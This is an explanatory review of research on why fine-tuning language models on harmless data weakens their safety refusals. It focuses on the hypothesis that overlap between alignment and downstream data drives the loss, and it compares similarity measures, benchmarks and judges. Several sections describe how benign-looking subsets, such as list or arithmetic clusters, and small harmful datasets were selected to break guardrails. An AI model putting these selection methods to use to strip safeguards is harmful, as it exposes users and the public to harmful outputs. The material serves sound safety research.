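# Overlap between safety-alignment data and fine-tuning data as a cause of safety loss in language models

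## Safety training, later fine-tuning and the overlap question

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it on examples, some of which teach it to decline harmful requests, such as those for weapons instructions or help with fraud. This tendency to refuse is the model's guardrail. Many users then fine-tune the assistant, which means training it further on their own data to suit it to one job, such as summarising chats. Since 2023, several research groups have found that fine-tuning often weakens the guardrail, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

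Researchers have not settled why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety guardrails. One proposed cause is similarity between the safety-alignment data, which taught the model to refuse, and the downstream data used to fine-tune it later. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that the guardrails weaken more when the two datasets are close together in the model's representations, the vectors of internal activations it computes for each text. Datasets can overlap in this sense without sharing any examples.

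### Three stages of training

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate how a model's guardrails change during training by following its response to the same request, for step-by-step instructions for building a bomb, at three points.

The first point comes after pre-training, in which the model learns the patterns of language and much about the world from a vast, uncurated body of text. This base model continues the request as it might continue any other text, with a stray sentence about not caring for its body, and neither answers nor refuses.

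After pretraining, developers fine-tune the base model on instructions paired with good answers and mix in safety-alignment data. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. This training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, largely because of the safety examples. When Hsiung and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on instructions alone, it gave unsafe answers to 63% of harmful test prompts. Mixing in about 7,700 safety examples reduced that to 3%.

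Downstream fine-tuning is the last stage, and usually somebody else carries it out: a company that uploads its data to a provider's fine-tuning service, or anyone who has downloaded an open model. In the illustration the model now answers "Sure" and begins to list steps. (The three replies are a sketch of the problem; the measurements come further on.)

The procedure itself makes the problem easy to understand. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ in the model's weights θ that solves

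$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here u is a user's message, s is the system prompt that precedes it, and a is the answer that the model should learn to give. The sum covers only the m downstream examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adds that a careful provider would also want the model's error on the safety examples to stay about the same as before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning does not impose this condition, so refusals survive only to the extent that the update happens to leave them unchanged. The overlap hypothesis is a claim about when that happens.

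### What the two kinds of data look like

A safety-alignment example pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal. In the set that Hsiung and colleagues used, one prompt asks how people get high on model glue. The reply declines, warns of brain and organ damage, and recommends support groups and hotlines. Another prompt asks the model for its favourite way to kill humans, and a third asks for insults against Arabs. The replies to these two open with the same words, "I cannot fulfill your request. I'm just an AI", and continue for a long, earnest paragraph. They are similar because the researchers took the prompts from a public dataset but the replies from Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's safety-trained version of Llama-2-7b, in order to rebuild a guardrail like Meta's.

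Downstream fine-tuning data look quite different from safety-training data. One instruction in the Alpaca dataset asks for three tips for staying healthy, and the answer is a numbered list covering diet, exercise and sleep. One in Dolly asks for the names of the four oceans. Each item in SAMSum pairs a messenger-style conversation with a short summary. These examples contain nothing harmful and give the model no practice in refusing.

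| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | About 200,000 conversations that teach a model to follow instructions | Instruction training |
| BeaverTails | 7,774 unique prompts on harmful subjects, with answers | Safety-alignment data |
| Alpaca | 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 | Downstream data |
| Dolly | About 15,000 general instructions and answers, released by the company Databricks | Downstream data |
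| SAMSum | 16,000 messenger-style conversations with summaries | Downstream data |

Readers cannot judge the overlap between the two datasets by reading them side by side, because the hypothesis concerns vectors that represent the texts. Hsiung and colleagues compare these vectors by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two of them), and a vector may reflect a text's format or tone as well as its topic. A refusal to discuss glue-sniffing and a summary of a chat between friends could therefore have similar vectors, even though their subjects have little in common.

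### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

This line of work began in October 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, even though both companies had put great effort into them. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. One epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca raised the share of harmful test prompts that drew a maximally harmful answer from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised it somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. Training on ten harmful examples for five epochs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

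Later work has also found the effect in newer models, though less uniformly. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and on Dolly, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case and did not come back down over five epochs.

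*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The team fine-tuned four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Safety generally fell in the first one or two epochs and then often recovered. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average. Qwen3-4B became safer. It gave unsafe answers to 27% of the test prompts before fine-tuning, and the version that did best on mathematics word problems gave them to 8.5%. Fine-tuning on harmless data can evidently make a recent model less safe, but it doesn't always do so, and the loss isn't always lasting. These models are also small by current standards, chosen because ordinary developers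 can afford to fine-tune them.

### Scoring the guardrail

All these percentages depend on a list of harmful prompts and a method of judging the answers. Qi and colleagues compiled the list that later became the HEx-PHI benchmark. They sorted the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit into 11 categories, including malware and fraud, and collected 30 prompts for each, 330 in all. Hsiung and colleagues also test their models on HEx-PHI. Nearly all their scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests they used a version with 300 prompts. If so, one changed answer moves a score by a third of a point.

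The two groups mean different things by "harmfulness score". In the older paper, GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 5, the harmfulness score is the average rating, and a separate harmfulness rate gives the share of answers that received a 5. Hsiung and colleagues run every answer through BEAVER-DAM-7B, a classifier released with BeaverTails, and their harmfulness score is the percentage of answers it marks unsafe. Lower scores are safer in both papers. The two papers' percentages are not comparable, because a mildly unsafe answer can count toward the later paper's harmfulness score but not toward the earlier paper's harmfulness rate. Within a single paper, comparing scores before and after fine-tuning gives the guardrail's durability, meaning how much of it remains.

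An automatic judge makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, and its verdicts mostly match those of people. In earlier tests, the judge that Fraser and colleagues used scored 0.81 against human raters on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Hsiung and colleagues used no human raters. They rely on earlier reports that automatic judges agree closely with people, and they call their scores proxy signals.

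The remaining errors are not spread evenly, however, and fine-tuning can make them worse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions answered with a single letter. The model then tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter too. Such replies give no harmful help, yet Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of them unsafe. The measured harmfulness reflected a loss of the ability to hold a conversation. A model trained only to summarise chats could conceivably develop a similar problem, and BEAVER-DAM-7B, a different classifier, might judge its replies more or less accurately.

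A judge can also count a reply as compliant when it does little harm. Fraser and colleagues give an example in which two fine-tuned models answered the same hate-speech prompt. Their judge recorded both as having fulfilled the request, although one reply was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic. Counting refusals and counting harmful answers can give opposite safety trends. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, it complied with more harmful requests after the fifth epoch than after the first, but gave fewer harmful answers. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. The same Llama-3.1-8B model, fine-tuned on mathematics, scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

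Chance also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed, and after four epochs the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A difference of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

### The overlap hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns two copies of one base model, each safety-aligned on a different dataset and then fine-tuned on the same downstream data with the same recipe. The two alignment datasets are equal in size and produce equally good guardrails at first, but the representations of one are closer, on average, to those of the downstream data. According to the hypothesis, the model aligned on the closer dataset will have the higher harmfulness score after fine-tuning.

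Overlap is therefore always relative to a fine-tuning task. The same thousand refusals may be similar to Alpaca but not to SAMSum, so no alignment set is "high-overlap" in itself. The comparison is also between alignment sets, with the task held fixed. A separate test would be needed to show that Alpaca damages a given model more than SAMSum does because it is closer to that model's alignment data, since the two datasets also differ in size, format and many other respects.

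Hsiung and colleagues expect safety training to protect a model least when its refusal examples are close to the downstream task. On their account, fine-tuning overwrites a guardrail formed on a narrow range of examples near that task. One could also reasonably have guessed the opposite, because such examples teach the model to refuse in the area where it is later fine-tuned.

Evidence for the hypothesis may concern whether overlap predicts safety loss, whether it causes the loss, or whether it is the main cause. These three questions are easy to confuse.

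Using overlap to predict safety loss requires the least evidence, since it would not matter why the prediction works. If models with higher overlap reliably lose more safety, a provider could compute the similarity between a customer's data and the alignment data of several candidate models, and pick the model with the lowest similarity. The prediction would have to hold across many models and tasks, though, and someone with access to the alignment data would have to compute the similarity. Most developers do not publish their alignment data, which is why Hsiung and colleagues built their own aligned models from base models.

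To show that overlap causes safety loss, an experimenter has to change the overlap and hold everything else constant. That is hard to do by selecting examples, because the examples closest to a task may also resemble one another, or share a topic or a length. Hsiung and colleagues report that the similarity scores of their closest subsets are tightly clustered, while those of their most distant subsets spread widely. If the distant subsets are also more varied in content, that variety might preserve the guardrail, rather than the distance from the task.

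Whether overlap is the main cause depends on the size of its effect. Hsiung and colleagues hypothesize that high similarity is "the root cause" of the vulnerability, but in their conclusion they call it a critical factor that others overlooked. Their headline result is a gap of 10.33 percentage points between models aligned on the most and the least similar examples. In that comparison, unsafe answers from the model with the least similar examples still rose from about 10% to 70%, so most of the damage occurred even with low overlap.

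There are other possible explanations for that remainder. Alssum and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often after training on harmless mathematics, sentiment-label and code data. They treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Forgetting and overlap are compatible explanations, since overlap might determine how fast a model forgets, but a model could also forget without any overlap. An experiment by Fraser and colleagues points to the answers in the new data. They kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions, replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, and fine-tuned that same model on the resulting pairs. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. They conclude that most of the loss comes from how new the content is to the model. This newness depends on the fine-tuning data and the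 model, and can be described without reference to the safety examples.

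## How the similarity of two datasets is measured

The measured overlap depends on the two datasets and on the model that turns their examples into vectors. Hsiung and colleagues use Llama-2-7B after instruction training on UltraChat, which can hold a conversation but has had no safety training. They pass every safety-alignment example and every downstream example through this model, then rank the alignment examples by how close their vectors are to those of the downstream examples.

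### From texts to a ranking

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector called a hidden state for each token at each of its layers. The procedure keeps one of these vectors per example, the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer. In the paper's notation,

$$f(z) = \mathcal{M}(c_t \mid i, c_{<t};\ \theta)$$

Here z is an example with instruction i, c_t is the last token of its answer, c_{<t} are the answer tokens before it, and M is the model with weights θ. For Llama-2-7B, f(z) is a list of 4,096 numbers.

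The score of an alignment example a is its average cosine with all m downstream examples t_1, …, t_m:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{f(a)\cdot f(t_j)}{\lVert f(a)\rVert\,\lVert f(t_j)\rVert}$$

The High-Sim subset contains the 1,000 or 5,000 examples with the highest scores. The Low-Sim subset contains the same number with the lowest scores, and a random subset of equal size serves as a comparison. The pool has only 7,774 examples, so the 5,000-example High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets must share at least 2,226 examples.

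Averaging discards some information about the task. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, s(a) equals the dot product of a's vector and the mean of the task vectors, so the mean is the only property of the task that affects the ranking. If a task is half recipes and half computer code, its mean lies between the two, and an alignment example very close to the recipes may score no higher than one moderately close to both.

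The calculation takes little compute. Comparing n alignment examples with m downstream examples, each a vector of length d, takes on the order of n·m·d operations, written O(nmd). For Alpaca that means about 400 million cosines. Hsiung and colleagues report 5 to 10 minutes on a single GPU for each downstream dataset, including the time to compute the vectors. They store the vectors for reuse and report that a new task effectively takes O((n + m)d) operations. Storing the vectors would not by itself remove the pairwise comparisons, but averaging the task vectors does, because each alignment example then needs only one product with the mean.

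### Two selection rules

The formula in the main text of the paper describes a different selection. For each downstream example, it takes the K alignment examples with the highest cosines, and the High-Sim subset collects all of these:

$$D_{\text{High-Sim}} = \bigcup_{t \,\in\, D_{\text{task}}} \text{Top-}K_{\,a \,\in\, D_{\text{align}}}\ \cos\big(f(a), f(t)\big)$$

The appendix ranks examples by averages instead. A case with two task vectors and three alignment vectors shows that the two rules can pick different examples. All five vectors have length 1, so the cosine between any two is their dot product.

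| Alignment vector | Cosine with task vector (1, 0) | Cosine with task vector (0.8, 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With K = 1, the main-text formula keeps two examples: (1, 0), the closest to the task vector (1, 0), and (0.6, 0.8), the closest to (0.8, 0.6). Ranking by averages and keeping one leaves only (1, 0). The example (0, 1) is the furthest from both task vectors, so the corresponding Low-Sim formula keeps only that one. The main-text formula can therefore produce High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets of different sizes, although the paper says it ensures equal sizes. The experiments probably used averaging, because it keeps exactly K examples and the caption of the paper's diagram of the procedure also describes it.

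The choice could affect which alignment examples the High-Sim subset contains. Picking neighbours for each downstream example would include alignment examples near every part of a varied task, even the small parts. Averaging favours alignment examples near the centre of the task, which may well be more similar to one another. The paper does not compare the two methods, so this is an inference.

### How the scores are distributed

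Hsiung and colleagues plot the scores of the 1,000-example subsets for four tasks: Alpaca, SAMSum, 100 list-style questions from Alpaca, and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. On Llama-2-7B, the High-Sim scores cluster tightly, while the Low-Sim scores spread widely. Since the subsets are equal in size, this means that the scores of alignment examples are close together near the top of the ranking and far apart near the bottom.

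The cosine similarities also depend on the model. The plotted scale runs from 0 to 0.8 for Llama-2-7B, from 0.2 to 1.0 for Gemma-2-9B and from −0.4 to 1.0 for Qwen3-0.6B, so a cosine of 0.5 may be high in one model and low in another. The paper describes the Low-Sim examples as "representationally orthogonal" to the task, which strictly would require cosines near zero. That description seems imprecise for Gemma, whose scale starts at 0.2.

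The ranges may differ because the vectors a model produces often share a large component, which raises every cosine regardless of what the texts are about. Subtracting the average vector before taking cosines would remove this shared component and might change the ranking.

### What the last token's vector may reflect

In a causal language model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole prompt and answer, which makes it a natural choice for summarizing the example. But training adjusts hidden states to predict the next token, so the last one may reflect how the answer ends as much as what it is about.

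Hsiung and colleagues did not test which properties of a text affect their scores, so the possibilities here are inferences. Topic and format may both matter. There is some evidence for format, because vectors of a similar kind from Llama-2-7b-Chat sorted Alpaca into groups by type of question, such as mathematics or coding. Length may matter too, since the refusals run to a long paragraph and many downstream answers are a sentence or a short list. The closing words are an especially plausible influence. One refusal in the alignment data ends by inviting further questions and another by pointing to hotlines. If such phrases change the last vector much, the ranking may partly sort refusals by how they end. Removing the final sentence from every refusal and ranking them again would show how large this effect is.

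The paper concedes that the analysis could come out differently with another layer or another way of prompting the model. Three choices seem most likely to matter:

- **Layer.** The final layer is the one closest to predicting the next word. A middle layer might give more weight to the subject.
- **Pooling.** Averaging the hidden states of all the answer's tokens would reduce the influence of the ending and increase that of the long moral appeals in the middle of a refusal.
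- **Encoder.** A safety-trained model might represent all refusals as one kind of text, and the differences between them, on which the ranking depends, could shrink.

A simple robustness check would repeat the ranking under each choice and count how many of the top 1,000 examples stay the same.

### Other measures of similarity

Other measures need different information and miss different things.

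| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of hidden states | Both datasets and a suitable model | Variety within each dataset; whether training on the task strengthens or weakens refusals |
| Sentence embeddings | Both datasets and a general-purpose text encoder | How the model being fine-tuned represents the texts |
| Distance between whole distributions | Vectors for both datasets and a rule for comparing pairs | Which examples account for the distance |
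| Gradient similarity | The model's weights and some reference examples | Effects that build up over many training steps |

Sentence embeddings come from a separate encoder, trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They are easy to compute even when the chat model's weights are secret. But two texts with different meanings and the same layout may have dissimilar embeddings while their representations in the chat model are similar.

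In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for correlations between properties of a dataset, including embedding similarity, and safety after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets, ranging from Alpaca and legal questions to two collections of harmful answers. They then ran three automated attacks on each resulting model to elicit harmful replies. To compare the attacks' success rate with 13 properties of the data, they used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

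| Property of the fine-tuning data | Correlation with attack success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 0.714 | 0.0009 |
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.708 | 0.001 |
| Variety of vocabulary in answers | −0.714 | 0.0009 |
| KL divergence of prompt and answer embeddings | −0.414 | 0.088 |
| Cosine similarity of prompt and answer embeddings | 0.038 | 0.881 |

The near-zero correlation for cosine similarity is not evidence against the overlap hypothesis, because the cosines compare prompts with answers within one fine-tuning dataset and do not involve the alignment data. The p-values also need caution. They are consistent with a calculation that used 18 data points, presumably three attacks on each of six models, but there were only six datasets. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.714 has a p-value of about 0.11.

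### Distances between whole distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two collections of vectors as wholes. It needs a kernel k, a function that scores how alike two vectors are. For alignment examples a and a′ and task examples t and t′, each drawn at random,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,t)]$$

When the kernel is the cosine, the last expectation is the average similarity that Hsiung and colleagues use. The other two terms measure how alike the examples are within each collection, and they can reverse which of two datasets is rated more similar to the task. In the example above, the single vector (1, 0) has an average cosine of 0.90 with the task and an MMD² of 0.10. The pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) has a lower average cosine, 0.84, but is closer to the task by MMD, with an MMD² of 0.02, because its mean is nearer the task's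 mean.

Such a distance would suit the hypothesis, which is about datasets rather than single examples, but there seem to be no published correlations between MMD and safety loss. The closest result is theoretical: in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on safety loss that includes a term for distribution mismatch. That term compares the inputs of the original safety data with those of substitute safety data used during fine-tuning, so it does not measure the distance to the downstream task.

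### Gradient similarity

An example's gradient describes how the model's error on that example changes as each weight changes. A small training step on one example also reduces the error on another if their gradients point the same way, and increases it if they point in opposite directions. Comparing gradients is more directly relevant to safety than comparing texts, because it indicates whether training on a chat summary would make a given refusal more or less likely.

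The sign works the other way round from representation similarity. On the overlap hypothesis, a high cosine between refusals and task data is a warning. A high cosine between their gradients would be reassuring. A single linear layer shows how the two measures are related. For one token, the layer's gradient is the product of its input x and an error signal δ that comes back from the output, so for two examples

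$$\langle g_1, g_2\rangle = (x_1 \cdot x_2)\,(\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)$$

The factor x_1 · x_2 is the similarity of the two examples' representations. It affects how strongly the examples interact, but when it is positive, the error signals determine whether they help or harm each other. A cosine between hidden states does not include the error signals.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients of safety data mostly oppose those of harmless mathematics and code data. In the few cases where they agree, the harmless examples improve safety. *GradShield* (2026) uses this idea to filter fine-tuning data. It multiplies the gradient of each example by the gradient of a safety score on separate test prompts, then excludes the examples likely to reduce safety most. This requires the model's weights and a set of safety prompts, but not the original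 alignment data.

Computing gradients takes a lot of processing, though less than it used to. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compress the gradients and calculate them only for the last four blocks of the network. This let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a public training set, whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to GCG, an automated attack. The same method can link texts that look unrelated. In models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, the team compared the gradients of code examples with those of the models' harmful replies on other subjects. The chance that a random insecure example scored as more similar to the harmful replies than a random secure one was 60% for a Qwen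 model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Do the scores predict safety loss?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared several scores that rank downstream examples by how much they should harm safety. For each score, they fine-tuned separate models on five subsets of 1,000 examples, ranging from the riskiest to the safest part of the ranking. If a score is good, the share of harmful requests that succeed should fall steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest. They ran this test with three models on Alpaca and Dolly, six settings in all.

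When subsets were scored by the similarity of their hidden states to harmful and safe reference examples, attack success never fell steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest. On average, it was only 0.6 percentage points higher after training on the riskiest subset than on the safest. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time after training on the subset rated riskiest, 52.2% after the middle one and 25.6% after the safest. With the gradient version of the same score, attack success fell steadily in one of six settings. LARF, which uses hidden states from layers chosen for their sensitivity to safety, did much better for Qwen3-8B on Dolly (84.2% after the riskiest subset and 1.1% after the safest) but failed to separate the riskiest and safest subsets on Llama-2-7b-Chat.

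The team's own score compares the weight change each example causes with the changes produced by harmful training and by safety training. It gave a steady fall in 10 of 12 tests, but it requires training extra reference models. It also depends on a correction for length. Without this correction, examples with short answers tended to score as riskier than they were, and the gap between the extremes for Qwen3-8B on Dolly shrank from 68.7 points to 12.5.

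These results are evidence against using hidden-state similarity as a general-purpose risk score, but they don't refute the overlap hypothesis. Wang and colleagues held the alignment data fixed and ranked the downstream examples, whereas Hsiung and colleagues did the reverse. Hidden states can evidently carry useful information. *DataShield* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each example shifts them along the direction that separates compliant answers from refusals. The 1,000 examples this score selected from Alpaca and Dolly were more damaging than those selected by the other scores in the comparison. A cosine over the whole vector may miss such shifts because it also reflects thousands of other directions.

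A score that ranks examples well may not identify a safe dataset. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that fine-tuning does more damage when the new examples' gradients conflict with safety. But models fine-tuned on the 100 examples with the least conflict still answered more than 52% of harmful requests, whichever form of alignment they had received.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces an Overlap Score, which is high when fine-tuning has moved the weights in directions to which the model's safe answers are especially sensitive. The score measures this change in the weights and does not compare two datasets. When the researchers updated all the weights of two small models, the score separated harmful data and bad medical or financial advice from harmless tasks such as SAMSum. It did not clearly pick out 100 ordinary-looking Alpaca examples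 that an earlier gradient method had selected as damaging. It also did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The score can be computed only after fine-tuning, when a provider could instead test the model on harmful prompts.

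## Clusters of similar examples inside ordinary datasets

The overlap hypothesis grew out of an odd pattern in harmless training data. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether some harmless examples damage a model's guardrails much more than others. They removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, then scored each remaining example by the cosine similarity between its representation in Llama-2-7b-Chat and those of a few harmful requests with harmful answers. They then fine-tuned the same model on the 100 highest-scoring examples.

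After fine-tuning on the selected Alpaca examples, the model fully complied with 71.0% of 520 harmful test requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples led to slightly less compliance, at 65.8%. The selected examples looked harmless, with content such as five ways to motivate yourself, four tips for saving money, and three false beliefs about men. The top Alpaca picks were all formatted as lists or bullet points.

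### Lists and arithmetic

He and colleagues also tried a second score that compares gradients instead of representations. With it, they selected a more varied set from Alpaca, which still had many lists but also included arithmetic and unit conversions. To test whether these formats do damage by themselves, the team fine-tuned the model on several other sets of 100 examples.

| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered (standard deviation over five runs) |
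|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Random Alpaca examples with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% (5.4) |
| Alpaca examples that ask for a list | 39.4% (7.0) |
| Alpaca examples that ask for a calculation or conversion | 56.3% (10.0) |
| Random examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 41.0% (17.5) |

The rewritten answers give the clearest evidence about format, because only their layout changed and the questions stayed the same. Lists are evidently not the only harmful format, since arithmetic examples did at least as much damage, and GSM8K, which contains only math word problems, did far more damage than a random sample of Alpaca.

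Closeness to harmful examples does not fully explain this either. On GSM8K, the representation score ranked examples in the wrong order. The model answered 18.3% of harmful requests after training on the 100 examples closest to the harmful ones, and 47.3% after training on the 100 furthest away. On Dolly the score worked, but less well than on Alpaca; training on the examples it selected raised compliance from 8.2% to 31.8%. The gradient score was more reliable across datasets, but only after He and colleagues changed it to favour examples whose gradients also differed from those of refusals.

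### The clustering test

Hsiung and colleagues looked for damaging subsets without using harmful examples as a reference. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat to compute a representation of each Alpaca example, then grouped these into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. The clusters roughly matched types of question. The team then fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions, and did much the same with a cluster from Dolly.

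| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to harmful examples, following He and colleagues | 40.67% | 52.33% |
| Random draw from one cluster | 56.33% | 68.67% |

These figures are harmfulness scores. The score was 0% before fine-tuning and 75% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Training on the cluster draws therefore raised the score most of the way to 75%, and further than training on the examples selected using a harmful reference set. With 300 test prompts, the gaps of about 16 percentage points amount to 47 more unsafe answers for Alpaca and 49 more for Dolly.

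Gaps of that size are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone. It is harder to say how much they would vary between training runs, because Hsiung and colleagues do not report the spread across random seeds for this test.

He and colleagues found that lists chosen by keyword did much less damage than their top-scoring examples (39.4% against 71.0%), but in the later test a random draw from a list cluster did more damage than examples chosen by the earlier method. This may be because the cluster contained a more uniform kind of list than the keyword search found. The papers also used different test prompts and judges. The later team may also have reproduced the earlier method imperfectly, since they describe it as using 100 harmful reference examples, while He and colleagues normally used 10. The later result shows that clustering can find damaging subsets of harmless data, but it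 is weaker evidence that clustering finds more damaging ones than the older method.

### Two readings of the result

Hsiung and colleagues consider two explanations for the damage. The first is that it is specific to lists. The representations of Llama-2-7b-Chat's alignment data may resemble those of lists, so training on lists would disrupt the model's refusals more than training on other formats. If so, data that look nothing like lists should do little harm.

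The second explanation attributes the damage to training on examples that closely resemble one another, whether or not they are lists. The model overfits to a narrow kind of data and loses what it learned before. If so, any sufficiently uniform cluster should be dangerous, including one of computer code.

Hsiung and colleagues take their result as support for the second explanation. But the test cannot distinguish between the two, because a cluster of lists is both list-shaped and narrow, and both explanations predict that it will do damage. Separating them would require knowing how close each cluster is to the model's alignment data. The test did not measure this, and Meta has not released that data.

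The Dolly cluster gives only limited help in choosing between the explanations. Its published examples ask the model to sort musicians into DJs and singers, to assign superheroes to Marvel or DC, and to name the four oceans. These are mostly classification questions with unnumbered answers, but nearly all the answers put one short item on each line, so a supporter of the first explanation could fairly call them lists. Scores for Alpaca's mathematics and coding clusters would have been more informative, but Hsiung and colleagues report none.

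The comparison with the older selection method has a similar weakness. The Alpaca examples closest to a few harmful ones were mostly lists, and they may have been as similar to one another as examples drawn at random from one cluster. Dividing about 52,000 examples into 20 clusters puts about 2,600 in each on average, so the examples within a cluster could still vary considerably. Hsiung and colleagues do not report the average similarity within either set, so the more damaging set was not necessarily the more uniform one.

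The earlier results on arithmetic are evidence against the simplest form of the first explanation, that only lists are harmful. They fit the second explanation quite well, since GSM8K is a uniform dataset and even a random sample from it reduced safety. But arithmetic could also happen to be close to Llama's alignment data, in which case a broader form of the first explanation could still be true.

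A more decisive test would use all 20 clusters. Researchers could rank the clusters by how similar their examples are to one another, and separately by how similar they are to refusals written by Llama-2-7b-Chat, which would stand in for Meta's data. They could then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on 100 examples from each cluster and see which ranking better predicts the loss of safety.

The overlap hypothesis is closer to the first explanation than to the second, because it concerns similarity between two datasets rather than within one. The clustering result suggested the hypothesis but is not evidence for it.

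### Had the model seen the examples before?

A simpler possibility was that Llama-2-7b-Chat had already been trained on these examples. Hsiung and colleagues checked this with Min-K% Prob, a method that Shi and colleagues published in 2024 for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. It averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the least likely tokens in the text, such as the lowest 5%. This average tends to be higher for texts in the training data, because other texts usually contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

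The team applied the method to the openly harmful examples, the two sets selected for closeness to harmful data, and the two sets drawn from clusters, using the least likely 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens. The averages were low for all five sets, which suggests that few if any of the examples had been in the training data. The 2025 version of the paper claimed that this ruled out earlier exposure, while the published version claims only that exposure has a low probability.

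The milder wording is better justified. The published chart has no bar for texts known to have been in Llama's training data, so it is hard to judge how low the averages are. The check also has little bearing on the overlap hypothesis, which does not require shared examples.

### The style of the test questions

Fine-tuning examples may also resemble the harmful requests used for testing. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) point out that many benchmark prompts combine a harmful subject with a requested format, such as a list. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples that asked for lists, and other copies on the same tasks phrased as requests for poems or with no requested format. They then tested each model on 2,134 harmful requests in the same range of styles.

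Models complied with harmful requests much more often when the style of the request matched their training data. A model trained on lists became more likely to write harmful lists, and one trained on poems became more likely to write harmful poems. Mixing in examples without a set format reduced the effect. One explanation is that the model learns to associate a format with harmless requests, and the association carries over to harmful requests in the same format.

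Some of the damage He and colleagues measured could have this cause, because their test set includes requests for step-by-step instructions and tutorials, which suit numbered answers. This cause would not easily explain why training on arithmetic had such a large effect on the same requests. For the clustering test, researchers could reword the harmful prompts so that none of them suits a list, then measure how much of the damage remains.

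### Outliers that also do damage

Outliers can also be very damaging to safety, as Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They reasoned that alignment fits a model to safe data, and that training on examples far from that data could push its weights towards harmful behaviour even if the examples contain nothing harmful.

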